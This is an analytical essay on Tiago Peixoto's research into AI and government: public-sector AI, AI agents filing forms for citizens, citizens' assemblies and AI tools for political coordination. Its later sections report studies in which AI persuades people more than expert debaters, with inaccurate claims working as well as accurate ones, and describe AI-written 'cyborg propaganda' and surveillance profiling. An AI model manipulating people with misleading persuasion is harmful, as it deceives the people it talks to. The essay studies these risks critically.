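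A government whose citizens speak a language with little written material online cannot simply buy a chatbot that works for them. Singapore has put $70 million into a model for Southeast Asian languages, and Iceland has worked with OpenAI to improve GPT's Icelandic. Countries that can't afford this could pool resources with neighbours that speak related languages, or let developers train models on public-sector texts.

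The brief cites studies from 2021 to early 2024, which tested models that have since been replaced. The studies support the mechanism, but they are a poor guide to how large the gap is now. They measure model performance, and nothing in the brief measures how much a weaker model harms the users of a public service.

### Jobs, taxes and unequal influence

The brief makes three other forecasts. The first is that AI will hurt employment in public administration more than in the private sector. Peixoto, Canuto and Jordan start from studies of exposure, which estimate how many tasks AI could affect. One suggests that AI could affect at least half the tasks of about 19% of American workers. The International Monetary Fund estimates that 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries are exposed, and expects about half of the affected jobs to benefit. Clerical work, compliance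 work and jobs that need a degree are especially exposed, and governments employ many people in all three.

They add that governments find it hard to dismiss or retrain staff. Peixoto saw this in conversations with officials responsible for postal services, in countries where parcels from online shopping had not made up for the letters lost to email. If a ministry can't easily cut staff, AI may leave it with people who have too little to do, and the cost would appear in the budget rather than in unemployment. The brief has no separate estimate for the public sector and calls for more research.

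The tax forecast follows from the one on jobs. If a company closes a call centre and buys an AI service from a sister company abroad, the government loses income tax on the wages. It may also lose tax on profits, because the company deducts the fee it pays to its sister. Tax authorities require companies in the same group to charge each other what unrelated companies would charge, but a one-off AI system may have no comparable price. The former staff may also need benefits. Each step is a familiar problem in taxing multinationals, which makes the direction of the forecast believable. Peixoto, Canuto and Jordan do not estimate how much revenue governments could lose.

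Their last forecast, declining responsiveness, is the most ambitious and the closest to Peixoto's earlier research. It rests on work by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found in 2005 that when rich and poor Americans want different things, policy follows the rich. Ordinary citizens still get much of what they want because the two groups often agree. Peixoto, Canuto and Jordan picture the two groups' preferences as overlapping circles. If AI makes incomes more unequal, the overlap shrinks, above all on taxes and social protection, and governments that keep following the preferences of the rich will become less responsive to everyone else.

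Public services could also suffer as people get richer and expect more, because some then leave for private schools or clinics. Those who leave are often the ones whose complaints officials found hardest to ignore, so the service gets worse for everyone who stays. The three conclude that inequality may be a greater danger to democracy than deepfakes.

Many studies in several countries find that policy favours the better-off. The argument also depends on AI widening inequality, which was a forecast in 2024, and it is even less certain how far preferences would then diverge. Still, the argument identifies a harm that could occur even if every AI system worked as intended.

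Peixoto, Canuto and Jordan think any improvements AI brings to government are unlikely to be enough, because companies adopt AI faster than governments do. They cite a World Bank finding that fewer than 20% of digital government projects fully meet their goals, and a review of 15 European AI projects that found success depended largely on the institution's existing abilities. They recommend international cooperation on tax and letting the public take part in decisions about AI, much as Brazil let any citizen contribute to its Internet Bill of Rights.

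### Agents for the few, queues for the many

In December 2024, Peixoto and Jordan made a proposal to address the concern about unequal services in *Agents for the few, queues for the many*. The piece is about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as filling in and submitting a form.

One person renewing a driving licence might pay for an AI agent that finds the form, completes it from her documents, logs in with her password and answers the office's questions while she is at work. Another might take a morning off to queue, learn that a certificate is missing, and have to come back. People with money already pay to avoid such queues. In Brazil they hire a *despachante*, a go-between who handles the bureaucracy, and in Britain they can pay extra to get a passport faster.

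Peixoto and Jordan argue that a government makes this worse if it bans agents or ignores them. The first applicant's agent then works in a legal grey area and poses as her, much as accountants do when they log in to tax websites with their clients' passwords. Companies that build agents must cover development costs and legal risk, so they charge high prices and sell to the well-off.

They propose three measures. An AI Opportunities Agency would operate alongside an AI safety agency and look for fair uses of agents in public services. An "agent power of attorney" would let a person authorise an approved agent to sign for a specified list of services. Companies would compete to supply approved agents, and the state would pay them a fixed fee for each application successfully completed. The second applicant could then choose an approved agent and authorise it to handle only the licence, at no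 charge.

The fee could work against the people it is meant to help. Peixoto and Jordan expect it to encourage companies to raise their success rates and serve a wider public. But if every success pays the same, companies have reason to prefer people with simple cases and complete papers over those with no fixed address or a missing birth certificate. A higher fee for difficult cases might solve this, but officials would have to define which cases are difficult.

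They also want the state to provide its own agent, a public option, from the beginning, because companies that control a market will fight to keep the state out of it. Their example is Direct File, the free online tax return that the US Internal Revenue Service launched in 2024 after years of resistance from tax preparation firms. The agency ran it for two filing seasons and did not offer it in 2026, which supports their warning that such services are fragile and shows that a public option can be withdrawn even after it launches.

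Peixoto and Jordan look to open banking as a model of regulation. It lets customers in many countries allow authorised companies to manage their accounts. The comparison works well for the approved list and for limited permissions, but less well for mistakes. A bank can often reverse a wrong payment, whereas an agent that puts a false statement on a benefits claim may expose its user to an accusation of fraud. Peixoto and Jordan do not say who would be liable.

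They concede that a slow approval process could fill the list with poor agents while the rich buy better ones elsewhere, and that a lax one could let criminals get on to the list and misuse people's digital signatures. But they argue that bad actors will enter the market anyway, and that doing nothing would leave it to them.

The premise that agents would be expensive has since become partly outdated. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 potential cases from 11 jurisdictions in which AI had set off a surge in demand on a public service. They think such flooding is probably widespread already, and that it comes mostly from language models producing text cheaply. If so, help with forms has reached far more people than the wealthy few, and people who apply without AI now wait in a longer queue behind those who use it. The summary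 in GovAI's *AI and Public Administration*, dated August 2026, adds that measures against surges can themselves make access less equal. For instance, a rule that everyone must apply in person would stop the bots, but people would again lose a morning to applying.

### The case against waiting

Peixoto published *Unwritten 2025* (2024) in the same month. It opens with a government official who is tired of hearing that her country should do something else before it tries AI. She tells him that "waiting is a decision that may cost us in the future", and he agrees. He writes that when he and his colleagues began to use mobile phones for participation, they knew what kind of democracy they wanted, even though they could not foresee what the technology would become. He contrasts Taiwan's use of technology to build consensus with the social media algorithms that deepened divisions in the United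 States and Myanmar. He wants the best available safeguards, and mocks a pitch to end wealth inequality with "blockchain-powered AI".

The case for caution is strongest where a mistake is hard to undo. Former federal officials told Lee that courts could overturn rules made with the help of AI, because American agencies must give reasons for their decisions and people generally cannot see how current AI systems reach theirs. An agency that loses such a case may have to start again, so using AI early can set it back years. In Peixoto's own brief, the European projects that succeeded were mostly in institutions that were already capable, which is another reason for caution.

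The two positions are compatible for some uses and not for others. The mayor's recorded calls in Ipatinga were worth trying without waiting, because the worst outcome was an annoyed resident. A system that refuses benefits is different, because a person it wrongly turns away may not eat that week. *Unwritten 2025* has no rule for telling these cases apart, though most of its examples are of the first kind, including Viamo, which uses AI to bring information to people in Africa through simple phones without internet access.

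Many governments are already using AI or planning to. Brazil's public sector uses more than 300 AI systems, and Portugal is planning an "agentic state". Peixoto's fear that the public sector would ignore AI therefore looks too pessimistic as a general forecast. But these examples mostly concern the state's own use of AI, while he and Jordan were writing about citizens' use. A ministry can run dozens of systems without giving residents a way to authorise an AI agent. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly similarly suggests that, in Britain, citizens' own use of AI could change public services more than anything the government builds.

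Boston's experiment in using AI to widen the public's access to government is closer to what the two had in mind. The city's chief information officer described it to the Burnes Center at Northeastern University. But existing government websites were not built for AI agents, and an agent that can book an appointment for one resident can also take every scarce slot in the city.

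## AI, deliberation and collective action

In *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025), Peixoto asks whether AI agents, which can help one resident get an answer from one office, could also help thousands of people get a government to change its policy. He wrote this position paper for the University of Southampton and addresses it to deliberative democrats, who believe that public decisions should come from citizens exchanging reasons as well as from counting votes. Many of them hope AI will make deliberation, or structured discussion, possible among thousands of people or more, but Peixoto thinks they have neglected what happens after the discussion ends.

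Their best-known method is the citizens' assembly, and one of their best-known successes was in Ireland. There, 99 people chosen by lot spent weeks studying abortion law, and their proposals shaped a referendum in which voters overturned one of the strictest bans in the world. Peixoto credits the assembly with setting the agenda but says its political force came from the public vote. Without such a vote, a government can adopt the recommendations that suit it and quietly drop the rest.

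### Whom an assembly represents

Citizens' assemblies usually claim authority on the grounds that they represent the wider population. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, argue that this claim is rarely justified. In an OECD database of assemblies and similar bodies, the median number of participants is 40. If 60% of the population supports a policy, 95% of random samples of that size will contain between 45% and 75% supporters, so an assembly can begin with most of its members opposed to a policy that most of the population supports. With 1,000 participants, the range narrows to 57% to 63%.

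Refusals are harder to fix. Among the cases that report a figure, a median of 4% of invited people agree to take part. If people who dislike meetings or distrust politics also think differently about the topic, even a large assembly will miss their views.

Organisers often stratify, which means choosing members so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and gender. Spada and Peixoto show that this can do little for a small group. Suppose organisers care about gender, which divides the population into two groups, and four other traits that each divide it into five equal groups. They would need 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 members to include one person of every combination.

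Some organisers also require 80% support for each recommendation to allow for sampling error, a rule that a practitioner defends in Deliberative Democracy Digest's *How representative is it really?* Spada and Peixoto answer that participants change their minds as they talk. If the people who stayed away had an argument that would have persuaded participants to choose option B, a 90% vote for option A is weak evidence of what the public would have decided.

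Even a perfectly representative assembly holds only one conversation, and a second group drawn in the same way might reach a different conclusion. To estimate what the whole public would decide after deliberating, organisers would have to run many assemblies in parallel and average the results. Spada and Peixoto did not know of anyone who had done this.

Citizens seem to care about these flaws. In *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, a survey experiment with 1,308 people, Micha Germann found that involving an assembly could make a decision seem much more legitimate. Minor biases in its membership substantially reduced that gain, and larger ones could eliminate it.

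Spada and Peixoto would keep assemblies but give them narrower jobs. An assembly can bring in a group that other consultations keep missing, as one in Vancouver did with renters in 2014. Choosing members by lottery also makes it much harder for an organised minority to take over. When the Obama White House let people submit and vote on questions online in 2009, seven of the ten most popular budget questions were about legalising marijuana, which observers attributed to a campaign by the lobby group NORML.

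### What larger numbers could add

Peixoto complains that people who want to scale up deliberation seldom say what problem this would solve. He lists seven benefits it could bring. Small assemblies already give their members three of these: civic competence, because people learn about an issue and practise reasoning about it; depolarisation, because they hear opponents' arguments; and inclusion, because they get to take part. Scaling up would extend these benefits to more people.

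He thinks small assemblies cannot deliver the other four goods, however well organisers design them. A larger body could be statistically representative and draw on local knowledge that nobody in a room of 40 has, which he calls collective intelligence. It might also have more legitimacy with people outside the room, who have little reason to accept a decision they had no part in. The fourth is responsiveness. His article with Spada weakens the case for statistical representation, because inviting more people reduces sampling error but does nothing about those who refuse.

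Peixoto ranks responsiveness first because he thinks it determines whether the other six matter. A government can hear from 10,000 well-informed citizens and change nothing. In his view, officials must do more than adopt a few easy recommendations. They must take the outcome seriously even when it is inconvenient, and show how it changed what they did.

Peixoto expects large numbers of participants to help, since ignoring 100,000 people should be riskier for a politician than ignoring 40. His review with Fox gives some reason for doubt, because most of the busiest platforms in it did not get a high level of government response. But those platforms mostly collected separate complaints, and a shared demand that thousands of people have discussed may be harder to ignore.

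### From agreement to pressure

*The Algorithmic Hand* mainly argues that agreement does not get governments to act unless people organise behind it. Peixoto's main example is the United States, where universal background checks for gun buyers and the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, have broad support but have stalled. He blames the influence of wealthy interests. Another possible reason is that opponents care more than supporters, since someone who tells a pollster they favour background checks may never base their vote on the issue. Either way, another large discussion that ends in agreement would change little.

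He contrasts this with the civil rights movement. He writes that Rosa Parks could hardly have used her time worse than by sitting on a randomly selected panel about segregation. Ella Baker, one of the movement's leading organisers, held many community discussions, but she used them to prepare people to act.

Peixoto therefore wants AI to reduce coordination costs, which are the time, money and information people need to act together. In the terms of the FixMyStreet formula, easier coordination lowers the cost of taking part, and better timing raises the chance that taking part makes a difference. As more people act, the institution finds it harder to ignore them. He calls this the "algorithmic hand", in contrast to the invisible hand of the market and the visible hand of the state.

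The NORML campaign is an awkward case for this argument. In January 2025, Peixoto and Spada treated it as a takeover to guard against. Ten months later, Peixoto proposed tools that would make such campaigns easier. He would presumably answer that NORML's supporters pushed a demand of their own, whereas his tools should serve demands that a broad public has already discussed. But any group could use the same software without holding that discussion first.

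### Three tools and an invented forecast

Peixoto's first tool would find the best moment to act by scanning legislative agendas, budget calendars, media coverage, lobbying records and weather data. It would alert a movement to a committee vote or a 48-hour window in which pressure might change the result. A second tool would keep a verifiable ledger of each person's contributions, such as calls, donations or doors knocked on. People often hold back because they suspect others will leave the work to them, and the ledger would show them that others are doing their part. The second tool could also set joint targets, for example by promising a field organiser once volunteers have made another 200 calls.

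The third tool would look for groups that share a goal without realising it. For example, campaigners for fair access to food and environmentalists who oppose waste might both want to reform farm subsidies. The software could suggest a joint message and set in advance when the alliance should end.

Peixoto gives an invented example of a forecast that a movement might get from the timing tool: 5,000 more calls from constituents by Wednesday would raise an amendment's chance of passing from 32% to 47%. If that forecast were right, campaigners who made the same effort on 20 such amendments could expect three more to pass.

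The 32% figure is an ordinary prediction. To make it, a system would need records of many past amendments, including their sponsors, timing and results. Its forecasts would be sound if about a third of the amendments it rated at 32% passed. The British government already uses a related tool, Parlex, which predicts how MPs will react to a proposed policy based on their past contributions.

The 47% figure is a causal claim, and past records alone cannot establish it. Campaigners tend to phone about amendments they think are close, and a news story that sways legislators may also prompt people to call. Amendments that drew many calls could therefore have passed more often even if the calls influenced no legislator. The system would also need data on how many calls each office received, whether the callers were constituents, and how the other side responded.

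A randomised trial could isolate the effect of the calls, as Peixoto's trial in Rio Grande do Sul did for reminders. He had tens of thousands of people to assign, but a legislature has far fewer amendments. Campaigners would need about 330 comparable amendments for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 32% to 47% at the 5% significance level. They would have to direct 5,000 extra calls per amendment at half of them, more than 800,000 calls in total.

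Randomising across legislators would take fewer resources, but it would measure the effect on individual votes. The effect on the amendment would still depend on how many legislators were close to switching. The result might also not hold for long, because an office that learns that software is organising the calls may start to discount them.

### What already exists

Peixoto says none of these applications existed at scale in November 2025. That still looks right for the tools as he describes them, but AI software that coordinates supporters is already on sale. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which real people post messages that a campaign's AI has written for them. One platform, LogiVote, writes a different comment for each user to post from their own account, and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

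Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a system that gathers millions of data points a day and builds psychological profiles of political targets. Kunst and colleagues link it to campaigns against Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and around Taiwan's 2024 election. For other products, they rely on marketing material, which they treat as evidence of what a company offers rather than what it has done.

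These products mainly spread messages. A system that also estimated the effect of each call and took its goals from public deliberation would do much more. Peixoto mentions a much smaller-scale tool that is closer to what he has in mind, Peter Levine's Civic Helpdesk, which drafts agendas and recruitment messages for grassroots groups.

### Richer opponents

Peixoto raises most of the serious objections himself. He expects that those threatened by democratic coordination will probably deploy such tools first and use them better. GoLaxy's work against the Hong Kong protesters fits that expectation.

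He replies that control of the technology matters more than the technology itself, and gives the example of a telephone service. In the early 1960s, callers in much of the rural American South had to go through operators, who were white and often blocked or monitored civil rights calls. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and other groups paid for WATS lines, which gave them unlimited direct calls within a region for a fixed monthly fee. Activists used the lines to report violence and coordinate their response. They suspected the lines were tapped, and later investigations confirmed FBI wiretapping, but the lines stayed useful because the movement decided who used them and what to do with the information.

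The example shows that people can benefit from a system they only partly control, which is a weaker conclusion than the one Peixoto draws. The movement governed its own use of the phone lines, but it did not own the network or keep the FBI out of it. Outside control would matter more with Peixoto's software, because the software would help decide whom to call, a choice that a phone line leaves to the caller.

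The work of Mancur Olson, whom Peixoto cites on free-riding, offers a better reason for optimism. Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large ones, in which each person can leave the work to somebody else. Ten drug companies, for example, can agree on a lobbying plan far more easily than ten million patients can. Software that makes coordination easier should therefore help the patients more, even if the companies have it too. It would not cancel out the companies' money, which could still buy better data and more advertising.

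Peixoto's proposed safeguards start with ownership. He distrusts corporate, state and philanthropic control, and suggests cooperatives, boards with several kinds of members, or public utilities instead. He also wants open-source models, traceable data, disclosure of funding, and a way for communities to override or abandon a compromised system.

Privacy is hardest to protect in the ledger, because a record of who did what for a movement is also a list of activists. Peixoto suggests techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A group could prove that its records contain 200 calls without naming the callers, though the proof would not show that the records were accurate.

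He cites an experiment as evidence that the public can help govern AI. Researchers trained a language model from the AI company Anthropic on principles from public deliberation, and the model became less biased while performing about as well as before. This shows that the public's principles can shape a working model. But the company still owned the model, and writing principles for a chatbot is very different from deciding which legislators a movement should pressure.

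### Hidden targeting and persuasion

Peixoto concedes that mobilising people becomes almost indistinguishable from manipulating them if they cannot see why software has chosen a target or a message. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, show how strong the manipulation could be. They ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position before and after talking to an AI or a human. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

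In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

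Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters less for a campaign that needs 5,000 calls by Wednesday. A bigger obstacle is that few strangers will talk to a campaign for as long as these paid participants did, a median of 14 minutes.

Hackenburg and colleagues think such AI could strengthen those who are already powerful, including the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. If it is cheap, it could also help small charities and grassroots groups compete.

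To protect against manipulation, Peixoto proposes putting deliberation first. Citizens would set priorities in public, and the people running a campaign would have to justify it by those priorities. He thinks this would make manipulation more visible and harder, but would not rule it out. Deliberation protects the choice of goal better than the conduct of the campaign. For example, the public could agree on lower drug prices after careful discussion, and a chatbot could then recruit callers with false claims about what the drugs cost to make.

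Kunst and colleagues propose regulating the coordination platforms behind such campaigns as political action committees, the American bodies that raise and spend money on elections, so that the public could see who directs the messages. This would complement Peixoto's approach, because it applies to campaigns that never went through deliberation.

### What people learn by doing the work

Peixoto also worries that people who follow prompts from software will not learn to organise. Civil rights activists learned to build coalitions and recover from defeats by organising. If software chooses the time, target and tactic, people may act in bursts that stop when the prompts stop.

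Peixoto's answer is a design rule that software may point out an opportunity, but organisers should choose the tactics. His own forecast shows why this rule would be hard to keep. An organiser who has been told that 5,000 calls will add 15 points needs a good reason to do something else. A volunteer who has always had such numbers may also never learn to judge without them.

In *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (2026), a paper from the research institute DemocracyNext, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues apply a similar test to deliberation. They list seven capacities that people build by taking part: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. For each, they ask whether a given use of AI strengthens the capacity or replaces it. An AI moderator that decides who speaks replaces a facilitator's skill, but an AI that privately hints to a beginner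 facilitator about who has been silent can help them develop it.

Chwalisz and colleagues propose a framework and leave measuring these capacities to future research. Peixoto's rule is also untested. One test would be to take the software away after a campaign and compare what the campaign's members can still do with what a group that never had the software can do.

### Technology, capacity and power

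Others doubt that technology is the right place to start. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández criticise the Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind. The system collects participants' written opinions, drafts a group statement, and revises the draft after participants rate and criticise it. In the developers' experiments, participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators. Oleart and Palomo Hernández object that participants never argue with one another, so the system produces agreement without the exchange of reasons that is supposed to justify it.

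Oleart and Palomo Hernández also describe a European Union citizens' panel whose organisers used an AI image generator to illustrate the people a policy was meant to help. Several of these invented people were women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panels. Oleart and Palomo Hernández would put the effort into parties, trade unions and social movements. Peixoto agrees with much of this diagnosis, including that deliberation without organised power changes little, but he still thinks the tools are worth building and testing.

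In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Weinberg (2026) argues that the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist but that public institutions lack the staff, procurement rules and audits to govern them. He warns that AI summaries tend to lose unusual views. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary may put them in a general category or omit them. This is a problem for Peixoto too, because a movement that acts on such a summary could campaign for an agreement that never existed.

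Weinberg also suggests using AI to track what governments do with citizens' recommendations and publish the results. This would be simpler than forecasting votes, and it would show more clearly when a government refuses to respond. But like the platforms in Peixoto's review with Fox, it would probably do more to help officials who already want to respond than to persuade those who don't.

Peixoto also blames a lack of will for keeping deliberation small. Those who could pay for it at scale have little reason to, because it might produce demands that threaten them. A drug company is unlikely to fund a citizens' assembly on drug prices, though it might sponsor one on innovation. He would rather have a few assemblies on questions of power, such as political donations, voting systems and media ownership, than many on bike lanes.

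Peixoto suggests that citizens use ballot initiatives or constitutional conventions to secure public money for these coordination tools. But winning a ballot initiative takes the kind of organised movement that he says deliberative democrats lack. He calls this the bootstrap problem and hopes that scandals and electoral deadlocks will create opportunities. He admits that proposing coordination tools may distract from the harder work of organising, and that deliberative democrats, himself included, "find it easier to design technical systems than to build political movements".
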